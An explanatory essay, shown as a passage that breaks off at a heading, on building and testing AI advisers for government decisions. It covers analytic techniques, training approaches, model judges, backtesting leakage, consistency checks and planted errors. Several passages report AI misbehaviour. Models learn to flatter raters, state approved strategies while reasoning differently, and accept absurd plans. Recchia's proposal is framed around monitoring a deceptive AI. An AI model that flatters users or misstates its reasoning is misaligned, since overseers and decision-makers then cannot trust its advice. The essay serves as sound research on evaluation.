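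The SWARM project at the University of Melbourne used ratings of this kind to test an online platform for group reasoning. Group members write their own analyses, rate and comment on one another's, and develop the strongest into a joint report. Van Gelder and colleagues reported in 2020 that analysts who worked in groups on the platform produced better-reasoned reports than analysts who worked alone. The result is encouraging for group work, but it concerns how well the reports were argued, not whether their conclusions were correct.

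### Scoring each factor first

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a different structure in 2019, for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of factors. They then assess each one separately, using evidence about that factor alone, and only afterwards form an overall view.

For the virus research, the minister might choose safety, likely benefit to vaccines, fairness to people abroad and the laboratory's competence as criteria, and have a different official judge each one. If one official judged all four after meeting the laboratory's charming director, liking him could lead her to raise every score. The minister would then mistake the effect of one good impression for four separate findings in the research's favour.

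People using this procedure make the final choice by intuition rather than by a sum like Heuer's, but they have to wait until they have seen all the scores. The idea comes from an interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers rated recruits on six traits, one at a time, and then gave an overall impression. The ratings predicted performance better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the overall impression was about as accurate as the sum of the six ratings.

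The army could compare its scores with how thousands of soldiers later performed. A minister makes few similar decisions, so the main evidence for using the protocol in government is its success in hiring. Her list of factors may also be incomplete, as her officials' list of outcomes was.

### AI that comments on drafts

One reason analysts avoid these procedures is that they take time. Many of the people Artner and colleagues interviewed thought the techniques took too long for short deadlines. In SC Media's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA*, the manager of REASON, an IARPA programme that is trying to solve this problem with AI, also says that analysts are often too busy to use them.

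IARPA's *REASON* compares the planned software to a grammar checker. While an analyst drafts a report, the software would show her relevant evidence she hadn't considered, including evidence against her view, and comment on the strengths and weaknesses of her reasoning. It would not write the report. If the minister's official wrote that the virus can't have escaped because no laboratory worker was ill, the software might point out that infected people sometimes have no symptoms, and find a record of a technician's absence.

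IARPA invited proposals in 2023, planned nearly four years of work on the technology and arranged for an independent team to test it. These documents describe the aims but don't report results. According to the text of the invitation, which HSToday reproduces, the goal is to substantially improve the quality of argumentation in reports. That goal fits the ratings under Directive 203 well, but a tool could improve the argumentation without making the conclusions more accurate.

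Experiments have tested language models on work close to parts of this task. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that models could summarise evidence and write good reports but struggled with deeper analysis. One model connected two people because their names were similar. Automatic measures of report quality gave unusually high scores, even across different sets of documents, because the reports shared so much vocabulary. The models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. The scoring problem is still relevant because it is another way a report can look better than its reasoning.

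*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) uses a more direct test. The researchers deliberately damaged reports from security operations centres, which monitor computer networks for attacks. One method was to remove or blur words such as "because" and "therefore", so that a report still sounded conclusive but no longer justified its conclusion. One damaged report dismissed an alert without explaining what had triggered it. Language models then commented on the reports, and people checked whether the comments covered the points in a set of reference reviews.

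Planting defects is a good way to test a reviewer, because the researchers know what it should find. But it tests only for defects that somebody thought to plant. It also doesn't show whether an analyst who receives the comments will reach a better conclusion. Testing that would require a trial like the one with the tribes.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes bringing structured techniques and forecasting closer together. An AI adviser could do this in the last step of Heuer's procedure. It could list antibodies in the technicians' blood as something to watch for and also state how likely they are under each hypothesis. The test results would then show how good its estimates were.

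### What carries over to AI advisers

Some of the difficulties people had should matter less for software. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, whereas a program can apply a rule the same way every time. A program can also use Bayes' theorem, so there is little reason for an AI adviser to copy a rule Heuer designed for people with pencil and paper. The officials would still have to examine the inputs. In the influenza example, the answer depends heavily on the claim that the connection with the pub is six times as likely if the virus escaped, and a language model may have little basis for that number.

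Correcting answers this way is also easy with AI models. A developer can ask a model for the probability of each hypothesis in a separate conversation, check whether the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, and adjust them if they don't.

Averaging carries over less well. If each estimate has an error variance of s² and any two errors have a correlation of c, an average of k estimates has an error variance of:

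s²(c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging the estimates of three analysts with independent errors would reduce the variance by two thirds. Averaging three runs of one model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by only 13 per cent, and averaging fifty runs would reduce it by less than 20 per cent. An agency should therefore combine models from different developers, or models and people, provided that their mistakes differ.

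No procedure in intelligence analysis supplies knowledge of the subject. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that general methods don't help an analyst interpret a report from inside another country's political system or understand how it reached her. Curveball's false claims would have scored well in a matrix. An AI adviser that had read every document in the ministry would have the same problem if the documents repeated one man's lies, and would need to trace each claim to its origin before counting it as evidence.

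An agency should not assume that a procedure designed to counter human biases will suit a language model. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation too early. A language model may do that too, or it may abandon a good explanation too readily when a user objects. In the second case, more prompting to consider alternatives would make the problem worse.

Mandel and colleagues published their trial fourteen years after Congress made the techniques compulsory. An agency that wants AI comments on its drafts could find out sooner whether the comments help. It could give them to a random half of its analysts, ask all of its analysts for probabilities on questions that will be resolved within a year, and then compare the two groups' errors as well as their prose.

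## Ways to build a wise AI adviser

Developers can try to make a language model a wiser adviser by changing how it learns, or by keeping the model as it is and adding something around it, such as a fixed series of steps or a second model that checks its work. Most of these proposals have not been built, and few people have tested whether any of them leads to better advice.

### Four approaches to training

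In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong compares four ways to train an adviser. He calls his ratings "hot-takes" and bases them on argument, not experiments.

His favourite approach is imitation. The developer chooses people it considers wise and trains a separate model to answer as each of them would. For each person, the developer takes a model trained on internet text and trains it further on increasingly serious writing, then on material from everyone chosen, and finally on that person's own words. The training signal is how closely the model's answers match what that person said.

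Suppose the health ministry used a model to imitate a retired chief medical officer. Leong's main argument for this approach is that the ministry could check the result. It could hide some of her past decisions from the model, see whether the model predicted them, and ask her about cases where it was unsure, whereas finding out whether advice was wise might take years. Leong also thinks a model that learns to fool its developers about what somebody would say is less dangerous than one that learns to fool them about what is true.

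But this check measures only how closely the model resembles the officer. If she is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, and the model agrees with her 90 per cent of the time whether or not she is right, the model will be right 74 per cent of the time. Her past decisions may also reveal little about problems she never faced. Leong replies that choosing a person also means choosing how she reasons about unfamiliar cases. That is true when the officer herself decides, but a model may learn her usual conclusions without learning how she reaches them.

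The most likely problem is a shortage of data. Wise people may refuse to take part, and those who have died can't answer new questions. The developer also has to decide who is wise, but Leong points out that other methods involve similar choices and make them harder to see. This seems right, since a minister can object to a named person more easily than to an average of thousands of anonymous ratings.

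The direct approach, as Leong calls it, is close to how companies already train chatbots. People write examples of wise answers and then rate the model's own answers, and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. This is easy to do, but it rewards whatever seems wise to the raters. A minister who asks whether it would be cowardly to refuse the virus research reveals which answer she wants, and the model may learn to give it. Raters may also approve an ambiguous answer because they interpret it sensibly. For example, "Trust the laboratory's experience" could mean that the minister should consult the laboratory or that she should approve whatever it proposes.

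Combining many raters' views causes another problem. Leong suggests that Warren Buffett might give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but that a mixture of their advice might be foolish. His remedies for the direct approach include a second model to check for flattery and manipulation. He would use every available remedy and "hope for the best".

In the principled approach, researchers first work out what wisdom is and then train a model to apply their theory. If they succeeded, the model's advice would be consistent and would hold up in new situations. But people would probably still have to rate how well the model followed the principles, so it could learn to please the raters. Leong expects the theory to remain unfinished, because wisdom has too many parts and researchers might have to replace several theories before they found the blind spots. Existing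 accounts of wisdom support his pessimism, since they disagree even about whether an evil person can be wise.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines elements of these two approaches. It leaves the model to apply the company's values, so Anthropic doesn't need a finished theory of wisdom, but somebody still has to assess the model's judgment.

Leong's last option, the scattergun approach, uses a fixed collection of principles and anecdotes. A model learns from users' ratings which items to show, and the user decides what to do with them. Because the model can't write anything new, it has fewer ways to manipulate people, though it can still slant the selection. The minister might receive "look before you leap", "he who hesitates is lost" and a story about yellow fever, and would have to work out which one applies. Leong considers this the weakest approach. He would improve it by having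 a deliberately limited language model add notes on how to apply each item.

Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, found this overview more useful than Leong's case for imitation, which didn't convince her. In comments that AI Impacts published, she called his analysis reasonable but not outstanding.

### Rewarding the strategy as well as the answer

Imitation and the direct approach both involve judging a model by what it says. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model trained this way might copy wise people's decisions without learning to manage its own strategies, a skill the researchers consider central to wisdom.

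One suggested change is to train the model in two steps, first to choose the right strategy, such as recognising when to be humble, and then to carry it out. Another is to have the model state both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are correct.

Suppose a developer trains two models on 100 laboratory applications, 30 of which lack an accident record that the model should ask for. Both models handle all 70 complete applications correctly. One always asks for missing records and gets 27 of the other 30 right. The other never asks, but also gets 27 right because most of the missing records happen to be harmless. If the reward depends only on answers, both models score 97, so the reward does not favor asking. If the reward requires both the right strategy and the right answer, the first model scores 97 and the second 70. The difference would matter if a laboratory left out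 its record to hide an accident, because the second model would not ask for it.

Somebody has to decide which strategy is correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest judging by what a wise person would do, or by whether the model's explanation is acceptable. It is easy to check whether a model asked for missing records, but harder to check whether it weighed several viewpoints, because that happens inside the model. The paper cites evidence that models invent explanations that don't match their actual reasoning, so a developer who rewards stated strategies may get a model that names the approved strategy while using another.

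Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that no amount of training will make a language model wise, because of how it is built. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far. Information doesn't flow from its later layers back to its earlier ones, and it has no explicit plan, although models do plan to some extent, for instance when they write rhymes. These features are weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because a model can write out its reasoning, reread it and revise it.

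### Adding checks to the design

If training isn't enough, developers could change the system itself. *Imagining and building wise machines* lists six designs, which its authors present as speculative:

- Checkpoints stop the model at set points and measure how confident and consistent it is. If its confidence is too low, it has to try again or look for outside confirmation.
- Source tags give each source a reliability score, which falls when its information leads to errors.
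- A controlling module chooses strategies for the rest of the system, while a separate auditor module looks for contradictions in the results.
- Narration has the model explain to the user how it is monitoring its own reasoning.
- In debate, several models have to agree on an important answer, or the answer has to survive cross-examination by other models.
- Offline replay has the model go back over earlier work between tasks, compare different lines of reasoning and correct its confidence levels.

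Each design depends on something that may be missing. A checkpoint does nothing if the model is confident in its mistakes. Curveball's lies about Iraqi weapons misled American analysts, and source tags would have helped only after somebody had discovered one of those lies. Models in a debate may all make the same error if they learned from the same text.

The closest thing to a test of a checkpoint is Anthropic's experiment with a tool that reminded Claude of its ethical commitments. If pausing to call the tool turns out to have mattered more than the reminder, that would be evidence in favour of checkpoints. The experiment measured Claude's behaviour but didn't test whether Claude gave people better advice.

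A much simpler option is to change the prompt. Johnson and colleagues describe research in which asking a model "could you be wrong?" led it to bring up possible errors and biases. An adviser could ask itself this before giving each answer, but it would also need to recognise when its original answer was right.

### Datasets of mistakes

Developers could also train models in narrower skills. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Recchia describes the skills that a system would need if its main job were to monitor a powerful AI that might be deceptive: finding false statements, recognising arguments that mislead by omission, noticing that errors have built up, and seeing how a plan could harm other people. AI Impacts' summary of his essay adds task decomposition, or splitting a large task into smaller ones.

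Errors can build up even when every step looks reasonable. If an argument has 20 steps and each has an independent 97 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. To create training examples, Recchia would have a model insert subtle errors into correct arguments so that they support false conclusions, and keep the altered arguments that fool the same model. Developers would then look for ways to detect that something has gone wrong without locating the error. For example, a student who puts her solution back into the original equation can see that she made a mistake even if she doesn't know where. Finally, developers would train a model on successful checks, including checks of arguments with no errors.

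For harm to other people, Recchia suggests business plans with hidden side effects, such as a plan to buy so much of a rare mineral that certain cancer treatments would become scarce.

These skills would be most useful if they carried over to new subjects, and Recchia thinks researchers should test whether they do. A model that learns to find errors in mathematics may not improve at finding them in philosophy. Nguyen liked the proposal's simplicity but noted that he hadn't analysed whether wisdom is something more training data would improve.

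Recchia has since helped build some of these datasets. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in subjects including medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked or described the errors, and models had to decide what was flawed and explain why. The table shows how often the best model and human experts correctly identified an error in some of the flawed material.

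| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that misjudge a computer program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for a bad reason | 40% | 26% |

The medical comparison uses a single clinician, and a group might have done better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. The last row matters most for an adviser that checks the minister's reasoning, because a bad reason that leads to the right decision this year may lead to the wrong one next year. Human experts often disagreed about these arguments too, so some of the difficulty may come from ambiguous cases.

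Recchia and colleagues tested existing models but didn't train any on the new datasets, so they didn't find out whether such training generalizes. The subjects they covered also have answers that experts can check, which many of the minister's questions don't.

### Research workflows

Jordan Arel's *Designing Artificial Wisdom* proposes a research organisation that breaks thinking into small steps and has language models carry them out. Arel calls each series of steps a workflow. To find research ideas about laboratory safety, for example, a workflow might:

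1. prompt a model with each of a thousand Wikipedia articles as a source of analogies;
2. drop the obviously weak ideas and improve the others;
3. write a report on each idea, including its advantages, disadvantages and likely cost-effectiveness;
4. check the reports for common biases;
5. compare the ideas in pairs, as in a tournament, until about a hundred remain for people to evaluate.

People would do most of the organisation's research at first. As the collection of workflows grew, a "meta-workflow" would choose and combine them to suit each question.

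Arel notes that simple workflows have enabled GPT-3.5 to write better code than its successor GPT-4 did without one. But a programmer can test code by running it, whereas the tournament relies on a model's opinions of the ideas. If the errors in those opinions vary as much as the ideas' true quality, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's apparent lead will be luck. Arel accepts that wisdom is hard to measure, and suggests estimating how bad an error would have been and how likely people were to avoid it without the workflow. For a rare catastrophe, both estimates would be largely guesswork.

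He also argues that workflows are unusually easy to inspect, since every step is in ordinary language. This helps when the minister wants to see where one recommendation came from, but less when there are a thousand reports to read. The written reasoning also may not be what produced the answer.

A companion essay in Arel's *Designing Artificial Wisdom* series describes AI coaches, including one that would help governments imagine how a plan might fail. Another would learn from biographies which ways of making decisions work for different people. Biographers tend to choose people who succeeded, so unless the developer added many accounts of people who failed, such a coach might learn that reckless gambles usually succeed.

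### Belief networks

Paal Fredrik Kvarberg, another prize winner, proposes making reasoning easier to inspect by turning part of it into a diagram. According to AI Impacts' summary, his essay *The Web of Belief* recommends representing beliefs as Bayesian networks, with AI helping to build and update them. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for a claim, arrows show which claims directly affect others, and probabilities describe how strong the effects are. *Bayesian networks* (Darwiche, 2010) describes them as a way to organise probabilistic information about a situation into a coherent whole, from which algorithms can derive further conclusions.

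Suppose an alarm goes off one night at the minister's laboratory. The network has three nodes: leak, power cut and alarm. Arrows run from the first two to the alarm because either can set it off. On any night there is a 1 per cent chance of a leak and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of a power cut. The last column shows the chance of each combination multiplied by the chance that it sets off the alarm.

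| Leak | Power cut | Chance of this combination | Chance of an alarm if it happens | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% |
| Yes | No | 0.9% | 90% | 0.810% |
| No | Yes | 9.9% | 50% | 4.950% |
| No | No | 89.1% | 1% | 0.891% |

The total chance of an alarm is 6.746 per cent, of which the rows with a leak contribute 0.905 percentage points. Once the alarm sounds, the chance of a leak is therefore 0.905/6.746, or 13 per cent. If the minister then learns that there was a power cut, only the first and third rows remain and the chance falls to 2 per cent. It rises to 48 per cent if she learns that there wasn't one, so she should ask about the power before doing anything drastic.

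The diagram also makes disagreements easier to find. An engineer who thinks a power cut alone sets off the alarm only 5 per cent of the time can change that one number. The chance of a leak after an alarm and a power cut then rises from 2 to 16 per cent. Someone reading a written report might take much longer to discover that the conclusion depended on this assumption.

Each extra yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities a node needs, unless the builder makes simplifying assumptions, and a language model that filled in those probabilities might be guessing. In this example, the network allows for unlisted causes only through the 1 per cent chance of an alarm with neither a leak nor a power cut. If technicians often test the alarm at night, that figure is too low and the network will overestimate the chance of a leak. Nguyen was pleased that Kvarberg had built and experimented with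 prototypes, but she doubted that the tool would have a big impact.

### A wisdom explosion

An adviser built in any of these ways might help people build a better one. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong suggests aiming for a wisdom explosion instead of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own intelligence. In a wisdom explosion, people and AI systems in one or more organisations would make each other wiser. Leong thinks wisdom could build on itself because wiser people are better at recognising good advice and noticing which assumptions to question.

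Suppose a team considers 100 changes to its adviser, of which 20 would help and 80 would each do as much harm as a helpful change does good. If the team judges each change correctly 75 per cent of the time, it will accept 15 good changes and 20 bad ones, and the adviser will get worse. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it will accept 18 good changes and 8 bad ones. With this mix of changes, the adviser improves only if the team is right more than 80 per cent of the time. A team below that level might not notice the decline, because it would use the same poor judgment to assess its progress.

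Leong agrees that there is probably a minimum level of wisdom, but thinks it may be low. He thinks people mainly need to avoid being too ideological to change their minds. He also concedes that intelligence is easier to train because developers can use problems with known solutions.

Leong thinks a wisdom explosion would be safer than an intelligence explosion because reckless people are less likely to want wisdom and would find it harder to start the process. If they did acquire wise AI, it might make them realise their foolishness. The last claim is optimistic, since wisdom may not require good aims. He also suggests that fairly weak models might be enough, since wise people aren't always the cleverest, but admits that o1, an OpenAI model that spends more computation on reasoning before it answers, made this less likely. He isn't sure that the idea of a wisdom explosion is coherent, but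 he thinks it is worth investigating.

### Whether this is ordinary capability research

Many of these proposals would also make AI systems better at achieving goals unrelated to wisdom. Nguyen raised this concern about Popper and von Stengel's plan to improve cross-context deduction, the ability to combine premises from different sources. She guessed that the plan would advance dangerous capabilities more than its benefit to philosophy could justify.

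Recchia has two replies to the worry that his datasets could give models risky abilities. First, if simple training or prompting is enough to bring out a skill, the model already had it, so much of the risk already exists. Second, the skill would help people supervise more powerful systems. But he isn't certain, and he would worry that a dataset about accumulated errors had added a new and risky ability if it greatly improved a model's general planning.

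Leong expects research on wisdom to have fewer side effects of this kind. But his example of useful wisdom is a coalition of AI safety groups that is good at strategy, coordination and persuasion. Most companies and armies would want those skills too, although Leong wants the persuasion to be free of manipulation.

Johnson and colleagues accept that building wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to halt all AI progress. But they argue that building it is clearly better than the status quo, in which companies rapidly make systems more capable without making them wiser. This is a reasonable answer to someone who opposes wise AI altogether, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between working on wise AI and making AI safer in some other way.

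Cotton-Barratt's aim of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is a more useful test. If companies will develop some of these skills anyway, outside work adds most on the skills they would be slow to develop. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models better at finding errors in code, so another dataset of programming mistakes may change little. They have less reason to pay for examples of plans that harm people who aren't their customers, so that part of Recchia's proposal is a better use of outside money.

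## Checking advice that no outcome will settle

Suppose an AI adviser tells the health minister to refuse the virus research, she refuses, and ten years pass without a pandemic. Nobody can tell whether her refusal prevented one, because nobody can see what would have happened if she had agreed. If a pandemic instead comes from birds in another country, she may still have been right to refuse.

Outcomes are weak evidence even when they arrive quickly. Suppose good advice leads to a good result 80 per cent of the time and poor advice 60 per cent of the time. After one good result, the odds that the advice was good rise by only a third. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a good adviser from a poor one at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester would need about 80 comparable decisions from each. The minister may face only one decision like this in her career, so checking her adviser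 requires indirect tests.

### Rating the reasoning

Psychologists measure wise reasoning by giving people a social dilemma, or a choice between things that are hard to compare, and asking them to reflect on what to do next. Raters then score the reflections against criteria fixed beforehand. *Imagining and building wise machines* suggests adapting these tasks for AI. Researchers would have to add enough context to make the situations realistic and change the details, because models have probably been trained on the published versions. They would also include problems that AI agents might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Raters would judge both what the system decided and how it chose its strategy.

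Questionnaires would be quicker but much less trustworthy. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them realistic tasks such as writing reference letters. Models that gave less sexist answers tended to write more sexist letters, and the results for racism showed a similar mismatch. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, one small model kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. A model that claims to consider other people's views may therefore be no better at considering them than a model that doesn't.

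Raters who read an adviser's reasoning avoid this problem, but they often disagree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated counselling sessions. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on overall quality and three of the four skills, and 0.03 on the fourth. As with intelligence reports, averaging across a panel makes ratings much more reliable, but it doesn't help if every member believes the same false claim or overlooks the same omission.

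Ordinary users are probably worse judges. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's ratings of language models reflected the raters' expectations more than the models' performance.

### Model judges

Language models can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Researchers usually defend this practice by showing that a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Five papers made this comparison for proposed scientific laws (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026)), emotional support (*What Users Cannot See* (2026)), plans for experiments (*Beyond Accuracy* (2026)), diagnostic reasoning about hospital patients (*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026)) and management advice (*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026)). The table gives kappa for the first two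 and rank correlations for the others. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Material graded | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific laws | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Emotional support | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.72 |
| Plans for experiments | 0.60 | similar or higher |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Management advice | 0.16 | 0.72 |

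People agreed well about scientific laws, where the criteria are definite, and hardly at all about management advice, which is closest to what the minister needs. In the last row, the model does better than the managers, but by less than the two figures suggest. The 0.16 is the average correlation between two individual managers, while the 0.72 is the model's correlation with the average of all 16, which is much less noisy. If every pair of managers correlates at 0.16, one manager should correlate with the average of the other 15 at about 0.34, which is the fairer figure to compare with the model's 0.72.

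Other measures of agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), more than 94 per cent of human ratings of forecasters' reasoning were within one point of a model's on a five-point scale. But if people give nearly everything a 3 or a 4, a judge that always answers 3 will be within one point nearly every time.

Kiuchi and colleagues' comparison should worry anyone who plans to rely on model judges. Four recent models scored counselling sessions between 1.2 and 1.9 points higher than experts did for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the four also reversed the experts' ranking of two kinds of session, so subtracting a constant from their scores wouldn't correct them. Experts gave an average of 2.4 to sessions in which the AI counsellor had minimal instructions and 3.2 to those in which the same model followed a structured procedure. GPT-5.5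 gave the same two groups 4.6 and 4.1. The judges often gave high scores for a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of shallow responses to the client's feelings. Some judges gave very similar scores each time they graded the same session, but this consistency didn't ensure agreement with the experts.

Model judges may also hide reasonable disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human and model graders of Thai law essays. Where the rules didn't say how to assess the reasoning, human examiners split between two coherent interpretations, while the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. A ministry that chose a model judge because it agreed with most experts could lose the minority view without noticing.

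*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) provides 951 rated critiques of arguments on philosophical subjects such as ethics and decision theory. More capable models did better on the dataset, but reasoning at length before answering didn't typically help. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used the dataset to test models as raters, one human rater provided the reference scores for each critique. A model's result therefore depends partly on that person's taste.

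### Choosing the best-rated answer

Ratings become more misleading when a developer uses them to choose between answers. Suppose ratings and true quality both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If they have a correlation of ρ, an answer with a rating of z has an expected quality of:

E(quality | rating = z) = ρz

The highest of 100 ratings is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.3, the expected quality of that answer is 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75 standard deviations above average. Its rating would place it in the top one in 160, but an answer of quality 0.75 is better than only 77 per cent of the others. Choosing from more answers widens the gap between rating and expected quality. The best-rated of 10,000 answers has a rating of about 3.9 and an expected quality of about 1.2.

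The rest of the high rating comes from features unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone. Choosing the highest-rated of 100 raises the combined effect of those features by about 2.4 standard deviations, three times as much as it raises quality.

Training on ratings makes this worse because it repeats the selection many times, and each round builds on the answers that were rated highly in the last. The correlation of 0.3 also describes ordinary answers. A model that has learned to sound certain and agree with the minister will give very different answers, which may be flattering enough to spoil the advice. The correlation can then fall below zero, so ratings keep rising while the advice gets worse.

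Averaging more raters' scores removes only the errors that differ between raters. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.25, close to the reliability of the counselling experts, averaging any number of them can raise the correlation with quality from 0.3 to at most 0.3/√0.25, or 0.6. The best-rated of 100 answers would then have an expected quality of 1.5. The remaining shortfall comes from tastes the raters share, so a developer would need a different kind of test to reduce it.

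### Past cases with the ending hidden

Backtesting means testing a method on past cases while hiding how they turned out. In early 1976, for example, a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu and the American government decided to vaccinate the whole country. The feared epidemic never came, some people developed a paralysing illness after vaccination, and officials stopped the programme in December. A tester could give an adviser only the documents available when the government decided and check whether it suggested making the vaccine but keeping it in reserve.

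The model has probably read about what happened after the decision. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge date from before the decision. The paper proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and basing the answer only on those verified to predate the decision.

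Later facts can also leak in through the test itself. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can deduce from a 2025 test date that the answer is no, because the tester already knows the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of questions in one published dataset, and 10 per cent in another, revealed their answers in a similar way. Search engines also leak later facts. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from after December 2018, the results still featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the Covid pandemic.

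Even a little leakage distorts scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast h and the actual outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Here w is the share of the gap between the honest forecast h and the outcome y that leaked information closes. The leak reduces the Brier score from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². If an honest forecaster would have given 30 per cent to an event that happened, the honest score is 0.49. Closing half the gap raises the forecast to 65 per cent and lowers the score to about 0.12, which achieves three quarters of the maximum improvement.

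The formula also shows that leakage helps most with outcomes that surprised people at the time, if the model's training data included enough later writing about them. Such outcomes include the famous disasters that a tester would most like to use.

The usual check for whether a model's training data included the outcomes is to see whether it does better on events from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only events from after their cutoffs. Four appeared to have been trained on the outcomes, which was impossible. Training data covers the period near the cutoff better than later periods, so the earlier questions were easier. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training data couldn't have included the outcomes. A ministry could also run tests using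 its own unpublished files. None of these precautions would show what would have happened if the government had chosen differently in 1976.

### Contradictory answers

A tester can look for contradictions without knowing any outcomes. Suppose the adviser tells the minister that the chance of an infection at the laboratory this year is 4 per cent, and that an infection would have a 25 per cent chance of spreading outside. Together these imply a 1 per cent chance of an escape. In a separate conversation, she asks directly for the chance that somebody is infected and the virus spreads outside, and the adviser says 0.2 per cent. The barrier she was considering is worth buying if the chance is above 0.5 per cent, so the advice depends on how she phrases the question.

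A trader who could bet with the adviser at these probabilities would make a certain profit. She makes three bets:

- She buys, for £2, a ticket that pays £1,000 if an infection occurs and spreads.
- She sells, for £10, a ticket that pays £250 if an infection occurs.
- She sells, for £250, a ticket that pays £1,000 if an infection spreads, and refunds the price if there is no infection.

| | No infection | Infection doesn't spread | Infection spreads |
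|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought for £2 | −£2 | −£2 | +£998 |
| Ticket sold for £10 | +£10 | −£240 | −£240 |
| Ticket sold for £250 | £0 | +£250 | −£750 |
| Total | +£8 | +£8 | +£8 |

Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the profit available from similar bets to measure how badly a model contradicts itself. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked one model 14 related questions about share prices on each of 100 occasions. The model often contradicted itself, but usually only slightly. On 48 occasions, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 per cent of the money staked, but the profit would have reached 1 per cent on only six.

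The test shows that at least one of the answers the minister received is wrong, but not which one. It also can't detect an adviser that is consistently mistaken. If the adviser had put the chance of an infection at 0.8 per cent, both conversations would have given 0.2 per cent, and the minister would have rejected a barrier she might need. For advice without probabilities, a tester can similarly reverse the options or change which side the minister seems to favour, and see whether the recommendation changes for no good reason.

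### Planted errors and debate

Planting an error in the minister's papers tests whether an adviser notices it. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* reports a small test of this kind with four models from 2025. One business plan treated 100 users in the first month as broad adoption of a product meant to solve loneliness worldwide. Another required a company to move half its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales, and a third told the model to invent the cause of an accident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged all three, while DeepSeek's model went along with all three. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the absurd target but refused to invent a cause.

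Only one plan of each type was tested, so this is weak evidence about which model is best. But when the researchers told the same models to find exactly three ambiguities in each task, the models correctly identified between 83 and 96 per cent. A test that tells an adviser to look for problems may therefore overstate how often the adviser will notice them without being asked.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If an adviser finds 16 of 20 planted errors and eight real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there were probably about ten real errors and it missed two. Real errors may be harder to find, though, because testers can only plant errors they know how to make. The tester should also include some sound papers, or an adviser that objects to everything will get a perfect score.

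Debate could expose errors that nobody planted. One model defends the recommendation, another attacks it, and a person judges the exchange. This can help because checking a specific objection is often easier than finding it. But adding critics doesn't help with errors that every model misses because they were all trained on similar text. If these make up 20 per cent of errors, and each model independently notices any other error 80 per cent of the time, one critic misses 36 per cent of all errors, two miss 23 per cent, and any number will miss at least 20 per cent. The more persuasive model may also win when it is wrong. Testers can measure how often this happens by holding debates on questions with known answers, though the judge may do worse on questions of value, where there is less to check.

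### The parts that do resolve

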